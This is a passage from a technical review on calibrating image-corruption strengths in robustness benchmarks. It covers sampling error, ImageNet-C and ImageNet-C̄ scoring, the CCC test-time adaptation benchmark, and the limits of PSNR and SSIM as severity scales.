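The straight line only approximates the curve between two grid points, so the researcher runs the model again at each interpolated strength. The model scores close to 80% with contrast, noise and the block, but 81.1% with darkening at 0.825, because the curve bends downwards between 0.80 and 0.90. The target strength therefore lies between 0.825 and 0.90. The researcher bisects this interval, testing 0.863 (75.4%), 0.844 (78.5%) and 0.834 (79.9%), and stops there. A second interpolation would have been quicker, since a straight line from 81.1% at 0.825 to 68% at 0.90 crosses 80% at 0.831, where the model scores 80.3%.

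### Sampling error in the drop and in the strength

Each drop comes from a limited number of images, so another 5,000 would give a slightly different answer. The size of the error depends on how many individual answers change. Let h be the share of images that turn from right to wrong and r the share that turn from wrong to right. The drop is h − r, and with n images its standard error is

SE = √{ [h + r − (h − r)²] / n }.

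Suppose predictions change from right to wrong on 11% of the images and from wrong to right on 1%. Accuracy drops by 10 points, with a standard error of √[(0.12 − 0.01)/5,000], or about 0.47 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9.1 to 10.9 points.

The formula applies because the researcher tests the same photographs before and after the change. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of 5,000 images, the standard error would be √[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/5,000], or about 0.71 points. One sample might contain harder photographs than the other. Pairing the images removes this difference, since the 88% of photographs whose result stays the same contribute nothing to the drop. Separate samples would each need more than twice as many images to reach a standard error of 0.47 points.

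If the target is a fixed accuracy of 80% instead of a 10-point drop, the relevant error is that of A(s) alone, about 0.57 points. Metrics that are not simple averages over images, such as average precision in object detection, have no such short formula. For these, researchers can use the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw images at random with replacement, keeping each clean image with its altered copy, and recalculate the drop each time. Questions that share an image should also stay together, because an image that becomes unreadable can spoil several answers. Bhutani and colleagues, for example, used 591 MMBench questions on only 149 images.

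The slope of the curve converts uncertainty about the drop into uncertainty about the strength:

SE(s*) ≈ SE(drop) / |A′(s*)|,

where A′ is the change in accuracy per unit of s. For contrast, accuracy falls by 80 points per unit of s, so an error of 0.47 points in the drop becomes an error of about 0.006 in s. The 95% range is about 0.751 to 0.774. With the same standard error, the range is ±0.006 for darkening, ±0.008 for noise and ±0.018 for the block. A researcher who reported that the block must cover 26.00% of the image would be giving two decimal places too many.

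The standard error also determines when to stop bisecting. In the example, accuracy on darkened images falls by 16 points between neighbouring grid strengths. After five halvings, the remaining interval spans about half a point, roughly one standard error. More halvings would fit the strength more closely to these particular 5,000 images without bringing it closer to the right value for other images.

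The check on held-out images also has sampling error. With another 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference between the measured drop and the target is about √2 × 0.47, or 0.66 points. A held-out drop between 8.7 and 11.3 points is therefore consistent with a correct calibration. A drop of 14 points would suggest that the two sets differ, for example in their proportion of dark pictures. If the researcher then adjusts the strength to fit the held-out images, they are no longer held out, and another check requires new images.

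### Curves that stay flat and then collapse

A classifier's performance may barely change over most of a transformation's range and then drop abruptly. Saxena and colleagues darkened the MMBench pictures to 70, 30 and 10% of their brightness. Models in the Qwen3-VL family lost 0.2 points at both 70% and 30%, and 4.0 at 10%. An elastic transformation, which warps the picture like a rubber sheet, lowered the same models' scores by 0.8, 6.0 and 25.3 points at its three levels. The strength that would produce a 15-point loss lies somewhere between the second and third levels, but three measurements are too few to locate it closely.

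A flat curve makes the strength uncertain. If accuracy changes by only 5 points per unit of s, the interval of ±0.9 points in the drop becomes ±0.18 in s. A steep curve determines s precisely, but a tiny change in s or in the image pipeline can then change the drop a lot. If accuracy falls by 48 points while s rises by 0.02, rounding s to two decimal places can change the drop by up to 12 points. Some parameters, such as JPEG quality, take only whole numbers, and two adjacent values can give drops on either side of the target.

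More grid points where accuracy falls steeply help to locate the target. The researcher should also measure and report accuracy at strengths slightly above and below the chosen one, so that readers can judge how much the match depends on the exact strength.

### Curves that rise as well as fall

Bisection assumes that accuracy falls as strength rises. Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by shuffling nearby pixels and smoothing the result, breaks this assumption in *VLM-RobustBench*. As Saxena and colleagues raised the width of the smoothing from 0.5 to 0.9 and 1.3, the Qwen3-VL models lost 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points of accuracy. The InternVL3.5 models' losses also shrank at each step. Perhaps the shuffled pixels confuse the models and stronger smoothing hides them. If the target were a 5-point drop, a search starting at 1.3 would find too small a drop, increase the smoothing, and probably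 move further from the target.

Across all their transformations with three levels, Saxena and colleagues found at least one reversal in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Chance probably explains many of the reversals on MMMU-Pro, because half of the results at the highest level there were losses of one point or less. If a transformation had no effect, the drops at the three levels would differ only by chance, and about five in six such curves would contain a reversal. They argue that the reversals are real effects and not sampling variance, because they fixed the random seeds. But the results still depend on which questions are in the sample (869 for MMBench and 532 for MMMU-Pro), and a single answer can create a reversal.

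A paired comparison of accuracy at the two strengths can show whether a rise is real or due to chance. If the rise is within sampling error, the researcher can fit a smooth curve that never rises. If it is real, several strengths may produce the target drop, and the usual choice would be the lowest, since it changes the image least. The researcher might instead limit the search to a range where accuracy falls, or treat the transformation as two separate effects.

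Accuracy needs its own check, because an orderly change in the images does not guarantee an orderly change in accuracy. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures, requires a measurable image statistic to move in one direction as severity rises. Eight of its nine corruptions meet this requirement directly. The guarantee covers only the average over a set of images, so the statistic can still move the other way for single images.

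### Random transformations

The measured drop depends on the noise seed, but much of this randomness averages out when every image gets its own independent noise. Suppose that in the worked example 20% of the images are borderline, meaning the model gets each of them right in half of all noise draws, and the rest always give the same result. Redrawing the noise on the same 5,000 images would then change the drop by about 0.32 points. The standard error of 0.47 points already includes this variation. Averaging five seeds would lower the standard error to about 0.37 points, and no number of seeds would bring it below 0.35, because the drop also depends on which images were chosen.

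Seeds matter much more when all images share one random pattern, such as a single arrangement of dust on the lens, because the 5,000 images then contain only one draw of the pattern. If five arrangements gave drops of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 points, the average would be 10 points with a standard error of 1 point, about twice the error from sampling the images. A researcher who tried only one arrangement could not estimate this error.

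During the search, it helps to keep the random draws fixed and change only their strength. For Gaussian noise, this means multiplying the same random numbers z by a larger σ. New draws at each strength add random variation to the curve of performance against strength, and can make performance seem to improve as the strength increases. *AegisBench* uses the severity to calculate each seed, so keeping the same noise at every strength would require leaving severity out of that calculation. After the search, the researcher should repeat the measurement with new seeds.

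### Targets that a transformation cannot reach

Some transformations never lower accuracy enough to reach the target. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores on MMBench by at most 0.3 points, even at quality 20 out of 100. The starting accuracy can also be too low to allow the target drop. None of the 133 altered versions of MMMU-Pro lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by more than 7.4 points, so none could reach a 15-point target. Preprocessing can also reduce a transformation's effect. For example, normalising each image separately cancels most of a loss of contrast.

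In such cases, Bhutani and colleagues keep the strongest level they tested and mark it as falling short of the target. This is better than omitting the transformation without comment, but a comparison between families still needs equal drops. The researcher can lower the target for all families to a drop that the mildest can reach, or extend the strength range if the stronger images still contain what the label depends on.

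### Differences behind an equal average drop

In the worked example, contrast, darkening, noise and the block all leave the classifier at 80%, but they may change its answers in quite different ways. A drop of 10 points can mean that 11% of answers became wrong and 1% became right, or that 20% became wrong and 10% became right. In the second case, 30% of the results changed. At the lowest severity on MMMU-Pro, Saxena and colleagues report that on average 2.2% of answers became wrong and 1.7% became right, so the total share that changed was nine times the net drop of about 0.4 points.

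*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger corruption did more harm to answers that had been right and also pushed some wrong ones towards the correct option. It interprets the gains as instability rather than better recognition. Researchers should therefore report both kinds of change along with the drop in performance.

The losses may also fall on different classes. With ten equally common classes, an average drop of 10 points could come from every class losing 10 points, or from two classes losing 50 each while the other eight lose nothing. If one of those two is pedestrians, a driving system has a far more serious problem than one would guess from the average. Losses can also vary with conditions within a dataset, such as crowd density. Hasan and Peng found that corruption raised the counting error by about 5 people in the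 sparsest quarter of their scenes and 32 in the densest. As a share of the crowd, however, the error rose more in sparse scenes (8.7 percentage points) than in dense ones (4.3).

Averaging over transformations hides even more variation. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) matched the average error of a new set of corruptions to that of ImageNet-C, at about 58%, but the errors on individual corruptions ranged from 32% to 85%.

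Transformations can also differ in the kinds of mistakes they cause. One may make a classifier spread its mistakes over all ten classes, while another may make it label nearly every unclear picture a cat. *BRUCE* (2026), a test of vision-language models on scientific questions, measures the loss of variety in a model's answers separately from the loss of accuracy. It also weights types of failure differently.

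Confidence matters when a system passes doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the classifier is 80% accurate on both darkened images and images with a block, but its average confidence in its wrong answers is 45% on the darkened images and 95% on the images with a block. Referring every prediction with confidence below 60% would catch many of the errors caused by darkness but few of those caused by the block.

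Some evidence suggests that the type of corruption affects how far a network's confidence can be trusted. *Beyond calibration* (2022) compared ImageNet photographs altered only by snow with photographs that each had one of 19 corruptions chosen at random, all at severity level 5. It measured how much true accuracy varies among images to which a network gives the same confidence. The variation was larger with snow alone, possibly because the effects of different corruptions partly cancel out in the mixture. The comparison matched the severity levels but not the drops in accuracy, so some of the difference may come from snow being harder or easier than the mixture. Adjusting the severity so that both sets lower accuracy by the same amount would remove that doubt.

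## How have benchmarks been built to a target error rate?

Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed five strengths in advance for each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, without calibrating them to any error rate. Neither their paper nor its appendices contain a rule for choosing the strengths. One appendix shows a frog under the five levels of impulse noise and describes the corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". In two later benchmarks, ImageNet-C̄ and CCC, the strengths were chosen using a model's errors.

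### ImageNet-C corrects for difficulty in the score

The preset strengths are very unequal in difficulty. AlexNet, the older network that Hendrycks and Dietterich use for comparison, misclassifies 43.5% of the clean photographs. Its average error over the five levels is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. They allow for this when they score a model. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at level s, the model's corruption error is

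CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)].

They report CE as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption. The average over all 15 is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a deeper and newer network, has a CE of 57 on brightness. Its average error on brightened images is therefore 0.57 × 56.5%, or about 32%. The same calculation gives the other errors in this table:

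| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error | Rise over its clean error of 23.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% | 8 points |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% | 23 points |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% | 47 points |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% | 53 points |

Impulse noise raises ResNet-50's error by more than six times as many points as brightness does, which is hard to guess from scores of 83 and 57. The division also gives the corruptions different weights in the mCE. One point of error adds 1/0.565, or 1.8, to the CE for brightness but only 1.1 to the CE for impulse noise. A training method that reduces error slightly on brightness can therefore improve the mCE as much as one that reduces error more on impulse noise.

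Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a "relative" corruption error, which compares losses of accuracy instead of error rates. They subtract each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 132 on JPEG compression because it loses about 23 points of accuracy where AlexNet loses 17, even though it still makes fewer mistakes on the compressed images. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, which makes it clearly more robust than AlexNet by the first score but slightly less robust by the second.

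The baseline in the mCE formula need not be AlexNet. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula with an unspecified baseline model. mCE values from two papers are directly comparable only if both used the same baseline.

### CrowdCC has preset levels of unequal difficulty

Some new benchmarks still use preset levels. CrowdCC, the crowd-counting benchmark that Hasan and Peng published in 2026, has 23 corruptions at three levels called Light, Moderate and High. Hasan and Peng chose the strengths in four ways:

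- For effects with a familiar control, they used the control's own units. Low light multiplies the exposure by 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2.
- For six effects that depend on how large people appear, they scaled the strength to the crowd. Motion blur is 5, 15 or 25% as long as the typical distance between neighbouring heads.
- For rain and snow, they kept measures such as contrast and brightness within the range of most real photographs of that weather.
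- They reviewed altered training images to check that the labelled heads were still visible.

None of these methods uses a counting model's error, and Hasan and Peng state that two types of corruption at the same level are not necessarily equally difficult. They tested 26 models on four datasets and measured how much each corruption increased the counting error relative to clean images. On average across models, datasets and levels, defocus in the distant part of the scene increased the error by 98.75%, Gaussian noise by 81.52% and cast shadows by 11.50%.

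The increase in error can also vary widely between levels of a single corruption. Defocus increased the error by 17.71% at Light and 181.89% at High, and even Light defocus did more harm than the average cast shadow. Level names also do not correspond across benchmarks. Gaussian noise at the High level in CrowdCC has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.08 at level 1 in ImageNet-C. The CrowdCC noise is still harmful, perhaps because a head in a dense crowd may cover only a few pixels.

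Seven of the corruptions, such as cropping, remove people from the picture, which changes the correct count. Hasan and Peng delete the missing heads from the labels and divide the average error by the fraction of heads that remain. If cropping removes 20% of the heads and the model miscounts the rest by an average of 8 people, the adjusted error is 8/0.8, or 10 people. Without the adjustment, a corruption could look easier just because it left fewer people to count.

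To compare models, Hasan and Peng adapt the formula from ImageNet-C and divide by the errors of CSRNet, a crowd-counting network.

It can be reasonable to leave the levels unequal. If defocus does more harm than shadows at the strengths found in real photographs, someone choosing a camera could not learn this from a benchmark that equalised their effects. But the ranking is informative only if the strengths are equally realistic for each corruption. Hasan and Peng compared the appearance of their corruptions with real photographs only for rain and snow, so defocus may rank high partly because they chose a severe High level for it.

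### ImageNet-C̄ matches the average error of ImageNet-C

Many training methods improve a network's score on ImageNet-C by altering the training images, a technique called data augmentation. Patch Gaussian, for example, adds noise to square patches of the images, and AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of changes to colour, contrast and geometry. Mintun and colleagues suspected that such methods help mainly with test corruptions that resemble the training alterations. To test this, they needed new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. The new corruptions also had to be as difficult as the originals, because otherwise a network might do worse on them only because they were harder.

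They built the new set, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), in five steps:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, and gave each one 10 strengths. People can still interpret the image at every strength.
2. For each corruption they formed seven groups of five strengths, some milder and some harsher. Within a group, the errors of an ordinarily trained network spread about as widely as they do over the five levels of ImageNet-C.
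3. They combined ten groups, each from a different corruption, into a candidate set. They kept a candidate only if the network's average error on it was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
4. They measured how far the corruptions in each candidate lie from those in ImageNet-C, using the internal features of a trained network.
5. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to this distance and kept the top ten. Of the candidates made up of those ten, they chose the one whose average error was closest to that of ImageNet-C.

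There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 10 of 30 corruptions and one of seven groups for each. Mintun and colleagues therefore sampled 100,000 candidate sets, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

The limit on the average error gives every training method the same starting point on both sets, so that improvements over ordinary training are comparable. It also keeps the search for unfamiliar corruptions from favoring strong ones. A heavily distorted image usually lies further from everything else in the feature space, so without the limit the search would probably have picked the hardest corruptions at their highest strengths.

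Mintun and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on both sets. These are some of the error rates:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 points |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 points |

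Patch Gaussian lowers the error rate on ImageNet-C by 8.8 points compared with ordinary training. On ImageNet-C̄ its advantage is only 1.1 points, and it falls behind AutoAugment. ImageNet-C̄ is no harder for the ordinarily trained network, so greater difficulty cannot explain the loss. Patch Gaussian seems to have taught the network to handle noise, and several of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are types of noise. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix loses just as many points but remains the best method in the table, so some of its benefit carries over to unfamiliar corruptions.

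Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Their errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, which supports the view that ImageNet-C̄ is not harder in general. It also means that a match made on ResNet-50 was a few points off for some other networks.

They made a second set for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, with similar results. Models with ordinary training had an error of 27.0% on the old corruptions and 27.1% on the new ones. From the old corruptions to the new, the error rose by 6.8 points with Patch Gaussian and by 1.6 points with AutoAugment.

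The error rates match only on average, over all ten corruptions and their levels. Errors on single corruptions range from 32% to 85%, so the choice of corruptions still strongly affects the result. Nearly all of the benefit of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian on the new set comes from two corruptions, a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern that hides parts of the picture. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without these corruptions, the two methods would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

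The match also depends on the file format. Mintun and colleagues applied all corruptions in memory, and saving the same images as JPEG files could shift the two averages by different amounts.

### CCC keeps difficulty steady while the corruption changes

An average over a fixed set of images is of little help when a model changes during the test. In test-time adaptation, a model updates some of its parameters as unlabelled images arrive. This can help it adjust to fog or darkness, but its mistakes can also accumulate. Press and colleagues say that a model has collapsed once it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation.

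Researchers had mostly looked for collapse with a sequence called CIN-C, which joins the 750,000 level 5 images of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end. Press and colleagues criticized this sequence because it is short, the corruption changes abruptly, and the difficulty jumps from one corruption to the next. If accuracy falls when the sequence moves from brightness to impulse noise, the new images may be harder or the model may be getting worse.

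The Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark applies two corruptions to every image and gradually weakens one while strengthening the other. It adjusts the two strengths so that an unadapted ResNet-50 stays at roughly the same accuracy. An early version appeared at a 2022 workshop under the title *CCC*.

The five levels of ImageNet-C are too coarse to reach a target error rate, so Press and colleagues interpolated the parameters to get severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Linear interpolation would give Gaussian noise a standard deviation of 0.15 halfway between levels 2 and 3. Interpolation can also strengthen frost gradually by changing both of its weights together.

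They then measured the accuracy of ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs for every combination of two corruptions and two severities. There are 15 choices for the first corruption and 14 for the second, and the two orders of a pair count separately. Each corruption has 21 possible severities. The number of images is therefore

15 × 14 × 21 × 21 × 5,000 = 463,050,000,

in line with the 463 million that Press and colleagues report. The result is a grid of 441 accuracies for each ordered pair of corruptions.

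A transition from one corruption to the next is a path through such a grid. It starts with only the first corruption present and ends with only the second. Each step either lowers the first corruption's severity by 0.25 or raises the second's by 0.25.

In an invented example, the target accuracy is 34%, and blur alone reaches it at severity 3. Lowering the blur to 2.75 would give 37%, and adding noise at 0.25 would give 33%, so the next step on the path is to add the noise, which stays closer to the target. From there, lowering the blur gives 35% and raising the noise to 0.5 gives 30%, so the next step is to lower the blur. The path continues this way until the blur is gone.

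The published pseudocode differs slightly from this step-by-step rule: it compares whole paths, including ones with different starting severities, and picks the one whose average accuracy is closest to the target. Single steps can therefore be well off the target, and some have to be, because certain corruptions are too mild on their own. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-50 had 76% accuracy on clean images and averaged about 68% over the five levels of brightness, so its accuracy at level 5 must have been at least about a third. A path that begins or ends with brightness alone cannot meet a 17% target at that point.

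At each step, CCC draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, crops and flips them at random, and applies the two corruptions. Slower transitions use more images per step. Combining three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders of corruptions gives 27 runs of 7.5 million images each. Paths at the middle difficulty average about 34 points, so one transition uses roughly 34,000 images at the fastest speed and 170,000 at the slowest.

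### How closely CCC meets its targets

Press and colleagues report target accuracies of 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. These are drops of 42, 59 and 74 points from a clean accuracy of about 76%, far larger than the 10 or 15 points in the previous section's examples. Over the full runs, the unadapted ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5%.

The match may be less close than it looks, because the code that Press and colleagues released generates the three difficulties with baseline settings of 40, 20 and 0. The figures in the paper may therefore be rounded results rather than the search's targets. If so, CCC-Easy missed its target by about 6 points. Sampling error cannot explain that gap, since an accuracy near 40% measured on 5,000 images has a standard error of only 0.7 points. One possible cause is the random cropping, which usually makes photographs harder to classify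 than the central crop used in a standard test.

The path lengths fit this reading. Every path in CCC-Hard has 41 points, the maximum, so each must start with the first corruption at level 5 and end with the second at level 5. A search with a target of 0% would be expected to use as much corruption as possible. CCC-Hard may therefore be closer to a maximum-strength test than to one calibrated to 2%.

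For studying adaptation, keeping accuracy steady matters more than its exact value. The unadapted network's accuracy varied little between the nine runs of each difficulty, with a reported spread of about 0.2 points for Easy and Medium.

### Collapses that the older sequence hid

Press and colleagues ran existing adaptation methods on both CIN-C and CCC. Tent adjusts a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. ETA does the same but skips images that are uncertain or resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving far from the original parameters. CoTTA learns from averaged predictions and keeps restoring a small share of the original parameters. The last method, RDumb, is their own. It runs ETA and restores the original network every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. The accuracies with ResNet-50 were:

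| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On CIN-C, ETA more than doubled the network's accuracy and showed no sign of trouble. On CCC-Medium, its accuracy ended up far below that of the unadapted network, which was about as accurate there as on CIN-C. CoTTA's accuracy was declining on CIN-C, but the sequence ended too early to show whether it would fall below the unadapted network's. On CCC, it did so at all three difficulties. EATA did not collapse with ResNet-50, but it did on CCC-Medium with a different type of network.

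The unadapted network's accuracy stays steady over a run, so a lasting decline in an adapted network's accuracy is good evidence that the adaptation is causing harm. Testing each difficulty separately also shows that ETA is safe when the unadapted network is right a third of the time but fails when it is right a sixth of the time. CIN-C could not have shown this because it mixes easy and hard corruptions.

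Besides keeping difficulty steady, CCC is ten times as long as CIN-C, has smooth transitions and applies two corruptions to each image. Press and colleagues attribute much of the difference in results to length, which is plausible for CoTTA's slow decline.

The length of the run alone is a poor explanation for ETA's collapse. If the table's figures are averages over whole runs, ETA classified only about 82,500 of the 7.5 million images in a CCC-Medium run correctly. At EATA's accuracy of 35%, it would have reached that total in the first 230,000 images or so, so it must have collapsed within less than a third of the length of CIN-C. The smooth transitions, the paired corruptions or the lack of easier stretches to recover in may have caused the collapse. A version of CIN-C with the same abrupt changes but equal difficulty throughout would help to separate these explanations.

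Image size and the number of classes may also matter. Tent had not collapsed after 100 million images from a repeating sequence of CIFAR-10 corruptions at level 5.

### Later uses of CCC

Researchers still use CCC to test adaptation methods over long periods. In *RDumb++* (2026), Mishra replaced RDumb's fixed schedule with resets that happen when the network's uncertainty changes suddenly. He tested this on the first million images of CCC-Medium runs, or streams of that length:

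| Images per step | No adaptation | RDumb | Resets triggered by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8% | 37.4% | 43.1% |
| 2,000 | 17.2% | 42.7% | 44.3% |
| 5,000 | 17.5% | 44.7% | 45.2% |

RDumb loses 7.3 points between the slowest and the fastest transitions, while the unadapted network loses only 1.6. Most of RDumb's loss therefore seems to come from faster change rather than harder images. The new method beats RDumb by 5.7 points at the fastest speed and 0.5 at the slowest, so it helps mainly when the change is rapid. Both conclusions depend on the images being roughly equally difficult at every speed.

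Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output. They do this when the predictions become more concentrated on a few classes. They report a 44.12% improvement over the best earlier method on CCC-Hard. This must be a relative gain, since accuracies on CCC-Hard are so low that a few extra points are a large relative improvement.

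Lim and colleagues also use a model's accuracy more simply, building a hard test from the four ImageNet-C corruptions on which the unadapted network scores below 10%, repeated 20 times. This ensures that every part of the test is difficult, but not that the parts are equally difficult. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) uses CCC for its long, smooth transitions. In separate tests, it sorts the level 5 corruptions by the original model's error, from easy to hard or from hard to easy, so that difficulty changes in a known direction instead of staying constant.

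Shortened versions of CCC lose some of its value. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) keeps the three difficulties, with unadapted accuracies of about 34%, 17% and 1%, but uses splits of 50,000 images, 1/150 the length of the original runs. With batches of 64 images, such a split allows only about 780 updates, so a method that resets every 1,000 updates would never reset. The split is long enough to measure how quickly a method adapts at a given difficulty, but too short to reveal a slow collapse.

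## Can severity be set by the image or by human vision instead of by a model's accuracy?

A severity measured by lost accuracy depends on the model used to measure it. When Mintun and colleagues changed only the training of ResNet-50, its error on the same ImageNet-C photographs fell by as much as 17 points. If a transformation lowers the accuracy of today's reference model by 15 points, it may lower a better model's by only 5, and the 15-point figure then describes a model that few people still use.

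A scale based on the image alone, or on what people can see, stays the same when models improve. Researchers can also fix it before testing any model, which keeps them from choosing strengths that happen to suit one. Image measures need no labels and work on a single photograph, whereas a drop in accuracy has to be measured over a set. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, prefer such measures to the transformation's strength parameter because the same brightening can help in a dark picture and harm in a pale one.

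The catch is that the scale should still reflect how hard the images are to recognise, and the common measures do this only loosely.

### PSNR measures average pixel error

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (x′ − x)² over all pixels and colours, and

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE).

Ten decibels less means ten times the squared error.

The formula often gives the right strength without a search. Turning a random fraction p of the pixels black produces an MSE of p times the average of x². Zhang and colleagues measured 12.8 dB on ImageNet photographs with 22% of the pixels black, so the average of x² must be about 0.24. The formula then predicts 26.2 dB for 1% black pixels and 17.8 dB for 7%, and they measured the same values. To reach 20 dB, a researcher would blacken about 4.2% of the pixels.

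PSNR ignores how the error is arranged in the image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an MSE of 0.1² = 0.01 before clipping, which gives a PSNR of 20 dB. Adding 0.1 to every pixel gives the same MSE and PSNR, even though it leaves edges and textures intact and the noise disturbs them.

Transformations with similar PSNR can reduce a model's accuracy by very different amounts. In ImageNet-C, PSNR on grey pixels before clipping falls from 20 dB to 6 dB across the brightness levels and from 22 dB to 8 dB across the Gaussian noise levels, so brightening is the slightly larger change at every level by this measure. Yet ResNet-50 lost about 8 points of accuracy on average to brightening and 47 to noise.

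Wickrema, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications*, compared four measures on 750,000 ImageNet-C images and reported that PSNR barely separated the severity levels of any corruption except brightness. The separation may look small partly because they rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues measured a clear PSNR fall over the five levels of Gaussian noise, from 24.5 to 13.4 dB, but a fall of only 2.2 dB for fog.

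### SSIM compares local patterns

SSIM compares small patches of the two images. Let a patch have mean μ and variance v in the original, and μ′ and v′ in the altered image, and let k be the covariance between the two versions. Then

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)(2k + C₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(v + v′ + C₂)].

The constants C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 keep the ratio stable in dark or flat patches. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches.

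In a patch with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, adding 0.1 to every pixel changes only the mean, and SSIM is 0.98. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead doubles the variance, and SSIM falls to about 0.68. In a smoother patch with a standard deviation of 0.02, such as a piece of sky, the same noise gives an SSIM of 0.15. SSIM therefore distinguishes two changes that have the same PSNR, but noise lowers it most where the image has the least detail.

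Neither PSNR nor SSIM accounts for where the object is. When Wickrema and colleagues altered only the foreground or only the background of about 500 photographs, both scores depended mainly on the size of the altered area. A classifier's answer is more likely to depend on whether the change affects the object or the background. Both scores also fell steeply when the researchers cropped a few pixels from the edges, a change that people can hardly see. The crop shifts the picture slightly, so its pixels no longer line up with those of the original.

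DreamSim, which compares images using features inside a trained network, did better on both tests. It reacted least to cropping and penalised damage to the foreground more. But using it makes severity depend on a model again. That model is at least fixed, though the differences it misses depend on its training data.

### Levels fitted to a range of PSNR and SSIM

Zhang and colleagues used PSNR and SSIM to set severity levels. They took four of their ten corruptions from ImageNet-C, but the other six, which imitate faults such as dead pixels and dust on the lens, had no established levels. They altered 500 images per dataset and chose strengths intended to make the images steadily worse, from a PSNR near 25 dB and a high SSIM at level 1 to a PSNR of 12 to 14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at level 5. They based these targets on the levels of ImageNet-C.

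They write that they did this before evaluating any model. But they also write that they set level 5 so that accuracy would drop clearly but stay above chance, which is hard to do without running a model. The levels may therefore depend partly on model results.

Only two of the six new corruptions meet both the PSNR and SSIM limits on ImageNet at level 5. A single strength parameter usually cannot satisfy both targets. The large opaque block, for example, lowers PSNR to about the intended value but leaves SSIM far too high. Fog and JPEG compression, two of the ready-made corruptions, also fall outside the limits.

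Even a close match on both measures leaves a wide range of difficulty. These three sets of images have nearly the same PSNR and SSIM, and the classifier is the one with 70% accuracy on clean photographs:

| Transformation | Level | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 5 | 18.0 | 0.47 | 14% | 56 points |
| Black pixels at random positions | 3 | 17.8 | 0.49 | 35% | 35 points |
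| Black pixels on a regular grid | 3 | 18.3 | 0.49 | 55% | 15 points |

The last two rows are the most surprising because they differ mainly in how the black pixels are arranged. The random version blackens 7% of the pixels and the grid 6.25%, but the random version lowers accuracy by 20 points more. Perhaps a regular pattern is easier for a network to filter out.

Similar image-similarity scores don't imply similar accuracy losses across datasets either. At level 5, the grid gives 12.2 dB on ImageNet and 11.8 dB on CIFAR-10, with SSIMs of 0.28 and 0.35, but the same type of classifier loses about 32 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 72 on CIFAR-10. The grid removes a quarter of the pixels on both datasets, but a 32-pixel image has far less detail to begin with, so less remains for the classifier to use.

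Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing severity levels across corruptions, but they also say that their own corruptions are often harsher at level 5 than the ready-made ones. On ImageNet, their six corruptions do distort images more as measured by PSNR, which averages 12.1 dB for them and 17.1 dB for the four ready-made ones (lower means more distortion). However, the classifier in the table is more accurate on their six, averaging 33% compared with 18% on the ready-made ones.

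### A separate statistic for each corruption

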